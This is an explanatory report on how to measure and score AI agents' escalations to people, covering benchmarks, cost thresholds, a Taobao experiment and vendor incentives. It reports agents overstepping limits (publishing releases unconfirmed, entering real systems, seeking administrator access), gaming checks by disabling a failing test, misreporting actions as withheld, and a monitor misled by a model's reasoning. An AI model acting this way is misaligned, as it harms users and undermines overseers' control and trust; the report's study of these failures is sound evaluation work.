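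Real data show a similar effect. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for breakdowns that developers had objected to. They found 0.132 breakdowns per turn when developers used an agent inside a code editor and 0.051 when they used one from the command line, a ratio of 2.6. But command-line sessions had more turns each. The published shares imply about 0.85 breakdowns per editor session and 0.68 per command-line session, a ratio of 1.25.

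Counting tool calls also gives more weight to agents that make more of them. Anthropic estimated that 73% of the tool calls made by its customers' agents had a person involved in some way. An agent that makes 1,000 small file edits counts 1,000 times in that figure, while one that sends a single important email counts once. The company could not link these calls into sessions, so it could not say what share of agents had human supervision. It also found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, which makes the figure an upper limit.

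The measured length of a turn depends heavily on how a turn is defined. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* measured minutes of activity between human inputs and found that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code runs lasted at least 94 minutes. Baumann and colleagues put the same threshold at 55 minutes, and Anthropic's February study put it at about 45. The studies also covered different users and periods. A long run isn't necessarily a long stretch of independent work. Jellyfish Research found one agent that had spent over three hours waiting for an automated build to finish. Its data also could not show whether a user was interrupting the agent or adding information.

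A rate per task would best reflect what most users care about, which is how often they have to help before the job is done. But one task can take several sessions, and tasks are getting bigger. OpenAI reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of users of its Codex agent gave it at least one task that would take a person over an hour. If a company's users move from ten-minute tasks to two-hour ones, questions per task could rise even if the agent asks fewer questions for the same amount of work.

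Sessions or tasks are useful units for estimating how much of a person's time an agent takes up. For safety, a better unit is an action that could do serious harm, such as a payment or a change to a live system.

### Three kinds of handover at Alibaba

Customer service records can include a separate measure of outcomes, which coding logs lack. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent for 17 days. The agent answered standard enquiries, which made up about 6% of chats, and the workers could take over at any time. They handled all other chats themselves. The remaining 345 workers handled every chat without the agent.

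Chats about enquiries that the agent was allowed to answer became about 15% shorter, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The researchers had no direct measure of whether a problem was solved, so they used the share of customers who came back about the same issue within seven days. That share did not change significantly in the main analysis, but it rose by 2.5 percentage points in an hour-by-hour version.

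Ratings also rose slightly, by 0.09 points, on the chats that supervisors handled without the agent. The supervisors switched away from these chats less often, probably because the agent had taken over some of their other work.

Wang and colleagues then grouped the agent's chats by how a person became involved. Software monitored each chat and handed it to a worker if the problem went beyond the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also step in before the software handed the chat over, which is closer to an interruption. The table compares each group with similar chats that a person handled from the start.

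| What led to the handover | Share of the agent's chats | Chat length | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | +21% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The worker chose to step in | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
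| No handover | 35.0% | −48% | no significant change | −0.86 |

The changes in length are converted from the coefficients of the study's logarithmic model. Wang and colleagues read those coefficients directly as percentages, so their figure of 65% for the time saved without a handover is too high.

This system's overall handover rate would be 65%, which would combine three very different results. When the agent met a problem it couldn't solve, the handover added time, but customers ended up about as satisfied as if a person had helped them throughout. When the software waited for signs of frustration before handing over, the handover usually came late in the chat, and customers were less satisfied and more likely to return. Workers who stepped in on their own usually did so earlier.

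The late handovers resemble takeover requests that reach a driver just before a crash, but there is limited evidence that lateness caused the poor results. Alibaba randomly assigned workers, not types of handover. Wang and colleagues matched chats on features such as the subject, the worker's record and the tone of the customer's first message, but they chose the frustrated group by what happened later. Some of those customers would have become angry with a person too, and many of the matched customers never became angry. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the harm from these handovers. For the same reason, it may make the chats with no handover look too good, since nobody has a reason to step into an easy chat.

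The researchers suggest that workers also gave up on frustrated customers. After these handovers, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages, versus about 10 after the other two kinds, and offered fewer solutions. They also accounted for 43% of the whole conversation, versus 60% to 65%, but a late handover would lower this share even if the worker tried just as hard.

The Alibaba chats that no person took over are the hardest to judge. Customers came back no more often after these chats than after talking to a person, so the AI agent seems to have solved their problems about as well, but they rated it much lower. Whether a person should have taken over depends on whether Alibaba's goal was to solve problems or to satisfy customers.

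### Agents that should have stopped

Developers notice some missed handovers because they see the damage. Of the 16,118 breakdowns that Tang and colleagues identified, only 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those, the agent went beyond what the developer had explicitly authorised, for example by publishing a release without confirmation. The agent could have asked first, but because it didn't, a count of escalations would leave these cases out.

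The 11 cases also include only those that a developer objected to in the conversation, so a breakdown may go unrecorded when nobody is watching. Where the logs showed how a breakdown was resolved, the agent had corrected itself without prompting just 3% of the time.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its own models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. As evidence grew that the systems were real, the models should have stopped and alerted somebody, but they tended to explain the evidence away or assume that the real system was part of the exercise. One stopped when it concluded that its surroundings were real. Another had tried to abort its task and couldn't, so better judgement would not have been enough without a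 working way to stop.

The seven runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, with no human input. By the usual measures, they would have looked successful, because the agents worked independently for very long stretches without asking questions or being interrupted.

Anthropic found the incidents only by searching old records. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which a model might have reached the internet. That search found three incidents, which took place over six runs, but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other cases as serious.

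The two searches show how much the measured rate of a rare event depends on the choice of exposure. Six runs in 141,000 is about 1 in 24,000, while seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, mainly because its denominator includes a vast number of transcripts in which the model had little or no chance of reaching a real system. Quoting it as the risk of such an incident would be like counting a car's miles on empty motorways when measuring its performance at junctions.

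Automatic monitoring could catch such cases sooner, but it can repeat the agent's mistake. Anthropic tested newer monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that could block actions as they happened reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another type, which reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious incident because it treated the systems as simulated on the basis of that reasoning.

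## Scoring whether an agent escalates at the right moments

Logs from working agents rarely show whether a task needed a person. Researchers can find out by setting tasks with known answers and checking which ones an agent would have got wrong and whether it escalated those. They also have to decide how heavily to penalize missed escalations and unnecessary ones, because an agent that refers everything to a person makes no errors of its own but saves nobody any work.

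### When a question is worth its cost

*Act or Escalate?* compares the expected costs of acting and escalating. Let p be the probability that the agent is right. If it acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and an error costs c_w. If it escalates, the person spends time worth c_l and, in the simplest version, always gets the answer right. Escalating is cheaper when c_l is less than (1 − p) × c_w, so the agent should escalate when

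p < 1 − c_l/c_w

If an error does four times as much harm as an escalation, the agent should act only when its chance of being right is above 75%. Counting the harm of an escalation as 1, an agent with a 70% chance of being right should ask, because the expected harm of acting is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. With an 80% chance, the expected harm of acting falls to 0.8, so the agent should go ahead.

The confidence threshold below which an agent should escalate depends heavily on how the cost of a review compares with the cost of an error. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, sets the cost of human review at about 64% of the cost of an undetected error, which would put the threshold at about 36%. If an error cost 100 times as much as a review, the threshold would be 99%.

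One system may also need several thresholds for escalating. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They assumed that missing a warm day is 100 times as bad as asking an expert to review a prediction, and that a false alarm is three times as bad. If the expert is always right, the model should refer a "safe" prediction when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a "too warm" prediction only when that chance exceeds 33%. An agent that can both draft and send emails similarly needs a separate threshold for each action.

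People also make mistakes after taking over, as the driving experiments and the studies of agent supervision found. If the person is right with probability q, an escalation costs c_l + (1 − q) × c_w on average, and the agent should escalate when

p < q − c_l/c_w

If q is 0.8 and the cost ratio is still 4, the threshold falls from 75% to 55%. An agent with a 60% chance of being right should then act, even though the person is more likely to be right. Asking the person would reduce the chance of an error by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.8 (0.2 × 4), less than the cost of 1 for asking.

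An agent should therefore escalate less to a person who is in a poor position to help, such as someone who has to judge hours of work from a one-line message. A better explanation from the agent raises q and makes more questions worth asking. The formula uses the same q for every task, although a task that is hard for the agent may also be hard for the person.

### Three agents and a thousand tasks

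Suppose three agents face the same 1,000 tasks, and each would get 100 of them wrong without help. Each escalation adds 1 penalty point, each error adds 4, and the person who handles escalations is always right. The table also includes an agent that never escalates and one that always does.

| Agent | Escalations | Errors caught | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalates | 0 | 0 | 100 | 400 |
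| A | 100 | 80 | 20 | 180 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 90 | 460 |
| C | 300 | 95 | 5 | 320 |
| Always escalates | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |

A and B both escalate 10% of their tasks, but B costs more than two and a half times as much. B is even worse than an agent that never asks. Picking 100 tasks at random would also catch about 10 errors, so B chooses what to escalate no better than chance. C leaves the fewest errors of the three, but it interrupts the person 205 times over tasks it would have got right.

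A costs less than C only if an error costs less than about 13 times as much as an escalation. If an error cost 20, A would cost 500 and C would cost 400. So a company can't choose between them without estimating what its errors cost.

The ranking also depends on how often the person makes mistakes. Suppose the person gets 20% of escalated tasks wrong, whether or not the agent would have got them right, and each error again adds 4 to the total penalty. A's penalty rises to 260, which is still better than never asking. C's rises to 560, which is worse than never asking, because the person now makes 60 errors on its 300 escalations.

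### Recall, precision and the risk-coverage curve

Recall is the share of the agent's would-be errors that it escalates. Precision is the share of its escalations that catch an error. Using the terms for handovers,

recall = needed handovers ÷ (needed + missed handovers)

precision = needed handovers ÷ (needed + unneeded handovers)

Coverage is the share of tasks that the agent handles itself, and risk is its error rate on those tasks.

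| Agent | Recall | Precision | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 90% | 2.2% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| C | 95% | 32% | 70% | 0.7% |

Recall and precision are each easy to game alone. An agent that escalates everything has perfect recall, and one that escalates only one obvious failure has perfect precision. Some developers therefore report both. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) gives figures above 90% for an agent that routes bank customers' cases.

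If the person is always right, escalations are worthwhile overall when their precision exceeds c_l/c_w, which is 25% in the example. C's precision of 32% is just above this threshold, while B's is far below it.

Many systems attach a confidence score to each decision and escalate when the score falls below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off makes the system escalate more, which lowers its coverage and, if the scores are informative, its risk. The risk-coverage curve plots the risk at every level of coverage. For an agent that escalates at random, like B, the curve is flat at 10%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) applies the curve to 125 agent actions and summarises it by the area underneath (smaller is better).

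A and C could be the same agent with different cut-offs, with C escalating everything A does plus 200 more tasks. Those 200 extra questions catch 15 more errors, which is enough to justify only 60 questions. The user should therefore prefer A's cut-off. C's overall precision is still above 25% because it includes the questions A also asks, which catch errors more often.

The curve depends only on how well the scores rank the tasks, so it can't show whether the agent will choose a good cut-off, which also requires calibration. An agent that overestimates its chance of being right by 20 points on every task has the same curve as a perfectly calibrated one. But if it applies the 75% threshold, it will act on tasks where its true chance of being right is as low as 55%.

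Better ranking doesn't guarantee lower costs either. Yu and colleagues trained a second model to predict when their river model would be wrong. It ranked errors slightly better than the river model's own confidence (0.889 against 0.869, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But it sent 44% of days for review, compared with 31% for a simple rule based on confidence, and had a higher average daily cost (0.567 against 0.416). When the threshold for review is as low as a 1% chance of error, small mistakes in the estimated probability cause many unnecessary reviews.

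### Eight models with different thresholds

*Act or Escalate?* tested whether eight language models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, follow the threshold rule. The main tasks used records of real human decisions. The models had to predict whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a user would rate higher.

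Each test had two turns. In the first, the researchers gave the model a statistic, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had received approval, and the model made a prediction. In the second, the model saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The researchers varied the percentage to see how sure each model had to be before it acted.

They fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% as the model's implied threshold. The thresholds ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even when its prediction was certain to be right.

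A model's size did not predict its threshold. GPT-5-nano's threshold was 91%, far above that of the larger GPT-5-mini, but the larger Qwen model had a higher threshold than the smaller one (81% against 56%). The prompts in this part of the study did not specify how bad an error was relative to an escalation, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error was about twice as bad as an escalation, and GPT-5-nano as if it was 11 times as bad. A company that swapped one for the other could see a large change in its escalation rate even if both models estimated their own accuracy equally well.

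To estimate each model's confidence in its own accuracy, the researchers removed the statement about accuracy and found which stated accuracy would have produced the same escalation rate. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

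This method assumes that a model acts on its own unstated confidence as it would on an accuracy figure given in the prompt. If a model escalates more often just because a prompt contains less information, the method will underestimate its confidence.

The researchers then told the models that an error carried four times the penalty of an escalation, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. The table shows how often two of the models made the choice with the lower penalty.

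| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs given, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs given | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs given and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen improved only when it was both given the costs and allowed to reason. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked better. Each example showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. Afterwards, Qwen chose the option with the lower expected cost in 98% to 100% of cases on every set of records, including the film ratings, which it had not trained on.

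However, the prompt had told the fine-tuned model how likely it was to be right, which is the hardest part of the problem. Without that information, its score fell to about 84% across all the cost ratios, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as an escalation. The training had taught it to apply the rule but not to estimate its own accuracy. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

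Each task was also a single choice between two options with known, fixed penalties. The recorded human decision served as the correct answer, so the person was always right. An agent that spends an hour on a task has to notice for itself that something is missing, and it makes many choices before anyone can tell whether the result is right.

### Finding the gaps in a longer task

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 programming and database tasks in which essential information has been removed or made unclear. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". There are 1,131 such gaps, three to five in most tasks, and many become apparent only after the agent has started work. The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. The colleague gives the missing information if the question is about a real gap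 and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

The benchmark measures recall as the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking, and precision as the share of its questions that concern a real gap. It combines them into a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. An agent therefore can't score well by asking about everything.

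The Ask-F1 formula also fixes how much a missed gap matters compared with an unnecessary question. Of the three invented agents, A would score 80% and C about 48%, no matter how much an error costs. Yet C is the better choice when an error costs 20 times as much as an escalation. Ask-F1 is therefore useful for comparing agents in general, but a company that knows its own costs should use those to compare them instead.

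The benchmark also measures whether the agent solves the task in at least one of three attempts. In the paper's tests, published in April 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 39% of the database tasks and 9% of the programming tasks. When it was given all the information at the start, it solved 91% and 69%. On database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved more of the gaps than GPT-5.4 (59% versus 23%), but a smaller share of its questions were relevant (36% versus 54%).

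Newer models do far better. The leaderboard at Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* gave these results on 5 December 2026:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (medium setting) | 77% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76% |
| GPT 6 Astra | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (medium setting) | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium setting) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38% |
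| GPT 5.4 | 10% |

The scores appear to be the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Their margins of error are about four to six points, so the order of the top three could be due to chance. Averaged over both kinds of task, the models in the April paper solved 77% to 87% when they had all the information. The best models now do about as well when they have to ask for it. The leaderboard's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is well above the paper's average of about 24%. The test conditions may therefore have changed, so it is safer to compare models within the leaderboard.

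A high score shows that the agent found the information it needed, but not how many questions it asked. An agent could solve a task after asking 50 questions, which few real colleagues would tolerate. The instructions also tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve.

Current models sometimes ask much less often on other kinds of work. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model tested asked in 5% or fewer. When agents asked about an omitted requirement on these tasks, they then met it in only 10 of 33 cases, partly because the simulated users limited how much agents could learn by asking.

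*iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents on mobile phones, found that the agents asked specific, easy-to-answer questions but often failed to recognise when they needed to ask one.

### Agents that carry on after they are stuck

An agent can also continue after it has all the evidence it needs to stop. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describe an agent that had to fix a bug in a folder it had no permission to change. By the agent's fifth step, the system had refused its edit, shown that the folder belonged to the administrator, and refused its attempt to change the permissions, so only a person could help. The agent then tried to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test, and ran until it had used up its 80 steps.

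The researchers created 12 kinds of obstacle in 102 repair tasks and ran eight models on them. For each kind, they defined in advance what an agent had to observe, and which reasonable fixes it had to try, before it had enough evidence to stop. These criteria distinguish stopping too early from carrying on too long, which a count of steps can't do.

When only outside help could solve the problem, agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34% of these runs used all 80 steps.

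The researchers then added a tool for escalating to a person, with instructions on when to use it:

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls after there was enough evidence to stop | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that hit the limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request, such as guessing a password | 3.9% | 0.7% |

The models were the same in both conditions, so an escalation rate partly measures the options and instructions a developer gives the agent. Even without the tool, agents could end the task and report that they had not verified their work, but many carried on. The tool's effect varied widely between models. The share of runs that hit the limit fell by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5, while the smaller Qwen model filed an escalation in only 20% of the runs where it needed help.

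Making escalation easier also caused some unnecessary handovers. In ten runs, an agent gave up on a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of those runs used GPT-5.6 Terra.

Stopping in time didn't guarantee a useful handover. An AI judge rated 74% of the escalation messages as giving the person enough to act on. Nearly all of them described the obstacle and the help needed, but 36% left out some of what the agent had already done or checked. A person who receives such a message has to reconstruct the agent's progress, which lowers q in the threshold rule.

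### Judging an action and taking it

Some benchmarks show a model an action and ask whether an agent should take it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared these judgements with what the same models did when they had to complete the task with tools. All ten models chose to ask less often when acting than when judging, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A company that tested only that model's judgements would have badly overestimated how often it would ask.

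In the acting version, the model chose its own action, so part of the fall could have come from it finding safer actions that needed no permission, such as moving a file to the bin instead of deleting it.

Agreement with human judges can be misleading too. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looked for risky words, and it agreed with three student annotators more often than eight of the ten models did. But the benchmark also contains 48 pairs of scenarios that differ in one important respect, such as whether the user can undo the action. The rule changed its answer in only nine pairs, compared with 22 to 34 for the models. The annotators agreed unanimously on only about half of the 156 scenarios, so the right answer was often open to dispute.

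Paired tasks make it harder for an agent to score well by always acting or always refusing. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs in which the agent should complete one task and hold back on the other. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so either habit scores zero.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right. On average, the models responded correctly to 81% of the tasks they should have completed, but only 59% of those on which they should have held back. The test included none of the models at the top of the current HiL-Bench leaderboard, so these figures describe an earlier generation.

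The benchmark checks what the agent did as well as what it said. In 115 runs, the agent took the action and then claimed to have held back. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which left the customer without a flight. A scorer who read only the final message might have counted these runs as successful escalations.

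### The right question at the wrong time

Recall is the same whether an agent asks a question before starting work or after doing most of it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of timing by leaving information out of the instructions and supplying it at a fixed point in the run. For one set of short tasks, the table shows the share that agents solved in at least one of three attempts.

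| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the run | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

A missing goal, such as what kind of report the user wants, affects nearly everything the agent does, so clarifying it loses most of its value early in the run. A missing input, such as which file to use, affects fewer steps, and the agent can sometimes work it out. By 90% of the run, supplying the input seemed to do more harm than good, although some of these results come from only a few tasks.

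In a separate test on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through on average, which would be too late in most cases where the goal is missing. These models are several generations old, but a benchmark that gives full credit for late questions would overrate any agent that asks as late as GPT-5.2 did.

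The best moment to ask can also be after the agent has acted. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that estimates how much an answer would improve the result, then subtracts a penalty for asking. When users could correct the result afterwards, the method often estimated no benefit from asking first. When they couldn't, it satisfied users' preferences about 6% better than asking every time, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask, which it also outperformed.

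### One person and several agents

The threshold rule treats the burden of a question as fixed, but when one person supervises several agents, one agent's question can delay the answer to another agent's. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a person who is available only some of the time and can answer one question at a time. While an agent waits, it can search existing records for the answer or continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

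Suppose two agents are stuck and only the person can help. Waiting costs 4 per period for the urgent task and 1 for the other, and the person is available half the time. The person should answer the urgent question first, which makes the other agent wait two more periods on average, at a cost of 2. c_l should include the cost of that delay. In the example with 1,000 tasks, an extra delay cost of 1 per question would double c_l and lower the threshold from 75% to 50%.

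The best order for answering agents' questions depends on every question in the queue. In an example from the paper, an agent with an urgent task has a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records, and an agent with a less urgent task has a 10% chance. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer the urgent question first. If a third agent that can't find its own answer is also waiting, the person should answer the less urgent question before the urgent one. The agent with the urgent task will probably find its answer in the meantime, so the person can get to the third agent sooner. No priority score based on one agent's situation alone can always give the right order, so testing agents one at a time can't show how well they will share a person's attention.

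An agent may also be right to ask more often when it has other work to do, because it can ask immediately and keep working while it waits. In one of the paper's calculations, the chance that the person would have to answer rose from 50% to 75% when the agent had one more piece of independent work, even though the agent followed the best plan by the paper's measure in both cases. A manager who judged the agent by how rarely it asked would penalise it for using its time well.

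Wang, Liu and Wang propose estimating how much each pair of tasks would delay each other and using those estimates to decide who asks. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. Its cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three simpler rules, such as always asking about the most important task first.

They also tried it with GPT-6.1 Sol carrying out purchasing tasks. When searching was expensive and the person was rarely available, the method cost 11% less on average than one that ignored the queue, though there were only ten trials and the saving varied greatly among them. When searching was expensive but the person was always available, there was no difference. The method assumes that the person is always right and that agents never act on a guess, so it helps decide when to ask but doesn't address whether to ask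 or risk an error.

A busy person may also give worse answers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of reviews. In the example with 1,000 tasks, agent C would lose its advantage over never asking if the person got 7% of its 300 escalations wrong, while agent A would keep its advantage until the person got 55% of its 100 wrong.

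## What a report on an agent's escalations should contain

Researchers can test agents on tasks with known answers, but most figures on deployed agents will come from the companies that sell or use them. Many of these companies earn or save money when an agent escalates less, so they have a reason to prefer a low count, as self-driving companies did.

### Who profits when an agent doesn't escalate

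The software company Intercom sells a customer service agent called Fin and charges its clients $0.99 for most "outcomes". Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* describes the usual outcome as a resolution, in which Fin gives an answer and the customer asks for no further help. Intercom doesn't charge when a customer asks for a person, or when Fin detects frustration and escalates. But if a frustrated customer reads the answer and leaves without replying, Intercom counts an "assumed resolution" and charges the full price. In one setting, Fin asks for some details after a customer requests a person, and Intercom can charge for a resolution if the customer then stops replying. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help.

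These terms also make guessing more profitable than asking. Intercom earns $0.99 if Fin guesses at an answer and the customer leaves, but nothing if Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies. Intercom does charge for a handover when Fin follows a client's instructions to end a particular procedure by passing the customer to a person, but not when Fin follows the client's general escalation rules. It could therefore charge for one transfer and not another, even if both customers had the same problem and reached the same employee.

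Other vendors have similar terms. Sierra usually charges nothing for an escalated case, according to its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*. Decagon offers a price per resolution with no charge for escalations, but Jiang (2024), in *Pricing the AI Agent Economy*, reports that most Decagon clients choose a flat price per conversation. One reason given is that an upset user may leave and "that gets counted as a resolution". A flat price removes the direct reward for avoiding escalations, though Decagon still judges its agents partly by the share of conversations they resolve without escalating.

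None of this proves that a vendor has designed its agent to keep customers it should hand to a human. A vendor that did so would risk losing clients, and Decagon also tracks customer satisfaction. The published terms don't show how many conversations assumed to be resolved ended because the customer gave up.

Companies that use agents can also want a low number of escalations. ITPro reports that Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in customer service on the grounds that a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports the staff's account that calls were rising and team leaders had to help answer them. The union says it took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal because the bank refused to be open about call volumes. The bank then reversed the cuts and apologised.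 Its statement in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* admits that it assessed the roles poorly, but not that its call figure was wrong, so the dispute over call volumes remains unsettled. Even if calls to staff did fall, part of the drop could have come from people who hung up on the bot.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also choose and tune models by their test scores. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent's code repair passes a set of checks. An agent that stops to ask a question scores zero, the same as one that submits a broken repair. Under this scoring, guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. With a 20% chance, a guess earns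 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns none.

They propose to fix this by stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. If t is 75%, an error loses 3 points. These scores are each one point higher than those in the 1,000-task example, where a correct action scored 0, an escalation −1 and an error −4.

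Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested whether scoring affects which improvements a developer would keep. They had four models answer each factual question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the technique. When the questions stated a penalty for errors, the technique raised every model's score at every penalty above zero. Without the technique, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so a model that never answered would have scored higher.

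A developer can also train an agent to escalate more often than it needs to. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) found that changing the reward for "I don't know" during training gives direct control over the balance between accuracy and false answers. A company that wanted to look careful could train its agent to ask permission for trivial steps, such as deleting a temporary file, and then advertise how often the agent consults people. The training experiments show that this is feasible, but they don't show that any developer has done it.

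### Eight items

A company's report would need at least the following to avoid the problems of the driving records.

| Item | What to publish | The driving problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The exact rule for what counts, with a version number | Apple's miles per event rose more than 6,000-fold when it changed its filter |
| Who started the handover | Separate counts for the agent, the user and automatic blocks | California's new failure form has no field for whether the car asked or the driver noticed |
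| Exposure | Tasks, sessions and actions, plus the human time spent | Self-driving miles left out difficult stretches that safety drivers drove by hand |
| Task mix and stakes | Separate rates for each type of task and for actions that could do serious harm | Without miles by road type, easier roads looked like better software |
| Time | How long the person had and took, including the slowest cases | Average takeover times hid the slowest drivers |
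| The person's success | The share of escalations that ended in a sound decision | Takeover time stopped at the first input, even if the driver then crashed |
| Missed handovers | An estimate from an audit, with its margin of error | Disengagement counts left out dangers that nobody noticed |
| Changes | Dates of new models, settings, instructions and staffing | Waymo changed its vehicle and its city together, so nobody could separate the effects |

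A recent change at Zendesk, which sells customer service software, shows why the definition needs a version number. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) sets out a new formula for the "automated resolution rate", the share of conversations that an agent handles alone. Until May 2026, the numerator included only "verified" resolutions, in which a check had confirmed that the customer got what they needed. It now also includes "contained" resolutions, which had no follow-up but also no such confirmation. An agent with 400 verified and 150 contained resolutions in 1,000 conversations would see its rate rise from 40% to 55% with no change in the agent itself.

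Zendesk told clients to expect a rise, still charges only for verified resolutions, and shows them separately from the other kind. It also recalculated up to two years of past conversations, so the trend on a client's dashboard stays consistent. But a figure that the client quoted in a 2025 report will no longer match the dashboard, and without a version number a reader might mistake the difference for progress. Publishing figures for one period under both definitions would show how much of the difference came from the change in definition.

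The record of changes should include staffing, because some companies adjust escalation to suit it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, by Wang and colleagues, gives the example of OpenTable, a restaurant booking service that can change its customer service agents' escalation thresholds when staff are scarce. Escalations might then fall during a busy holiday week because the agent has to be more sure that it needs help before it escalates. That may be a sensible response to a queue, but missed handovers would probably rise in the same week.

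Most agents can wait for an answer, so the time item needs adapting. The report should state how many questions arrived while the person could still change the result.

A person's reply is also poor evidence that an escalation succeeded. Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts, so counting every reply as a success would leave almost no failures to report. Someone has to check a sample of the decisions once their results are known.

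### Auditing the cases that nobody saw

Missed handovers are the hardest item to fill in, because the agent's own log contains no event to count. A company can estimate them from a random sample:

1. List every case that the agent completed without escalating during the period.
2. After the work is finished, draw some of those cases at random.
3. Give reviewers the full record and whatever happened afterwards, and have them decide whether the agent should have escalated under the published definition.
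4. Multiply the share of misses in the sample by the number of cases on the list.

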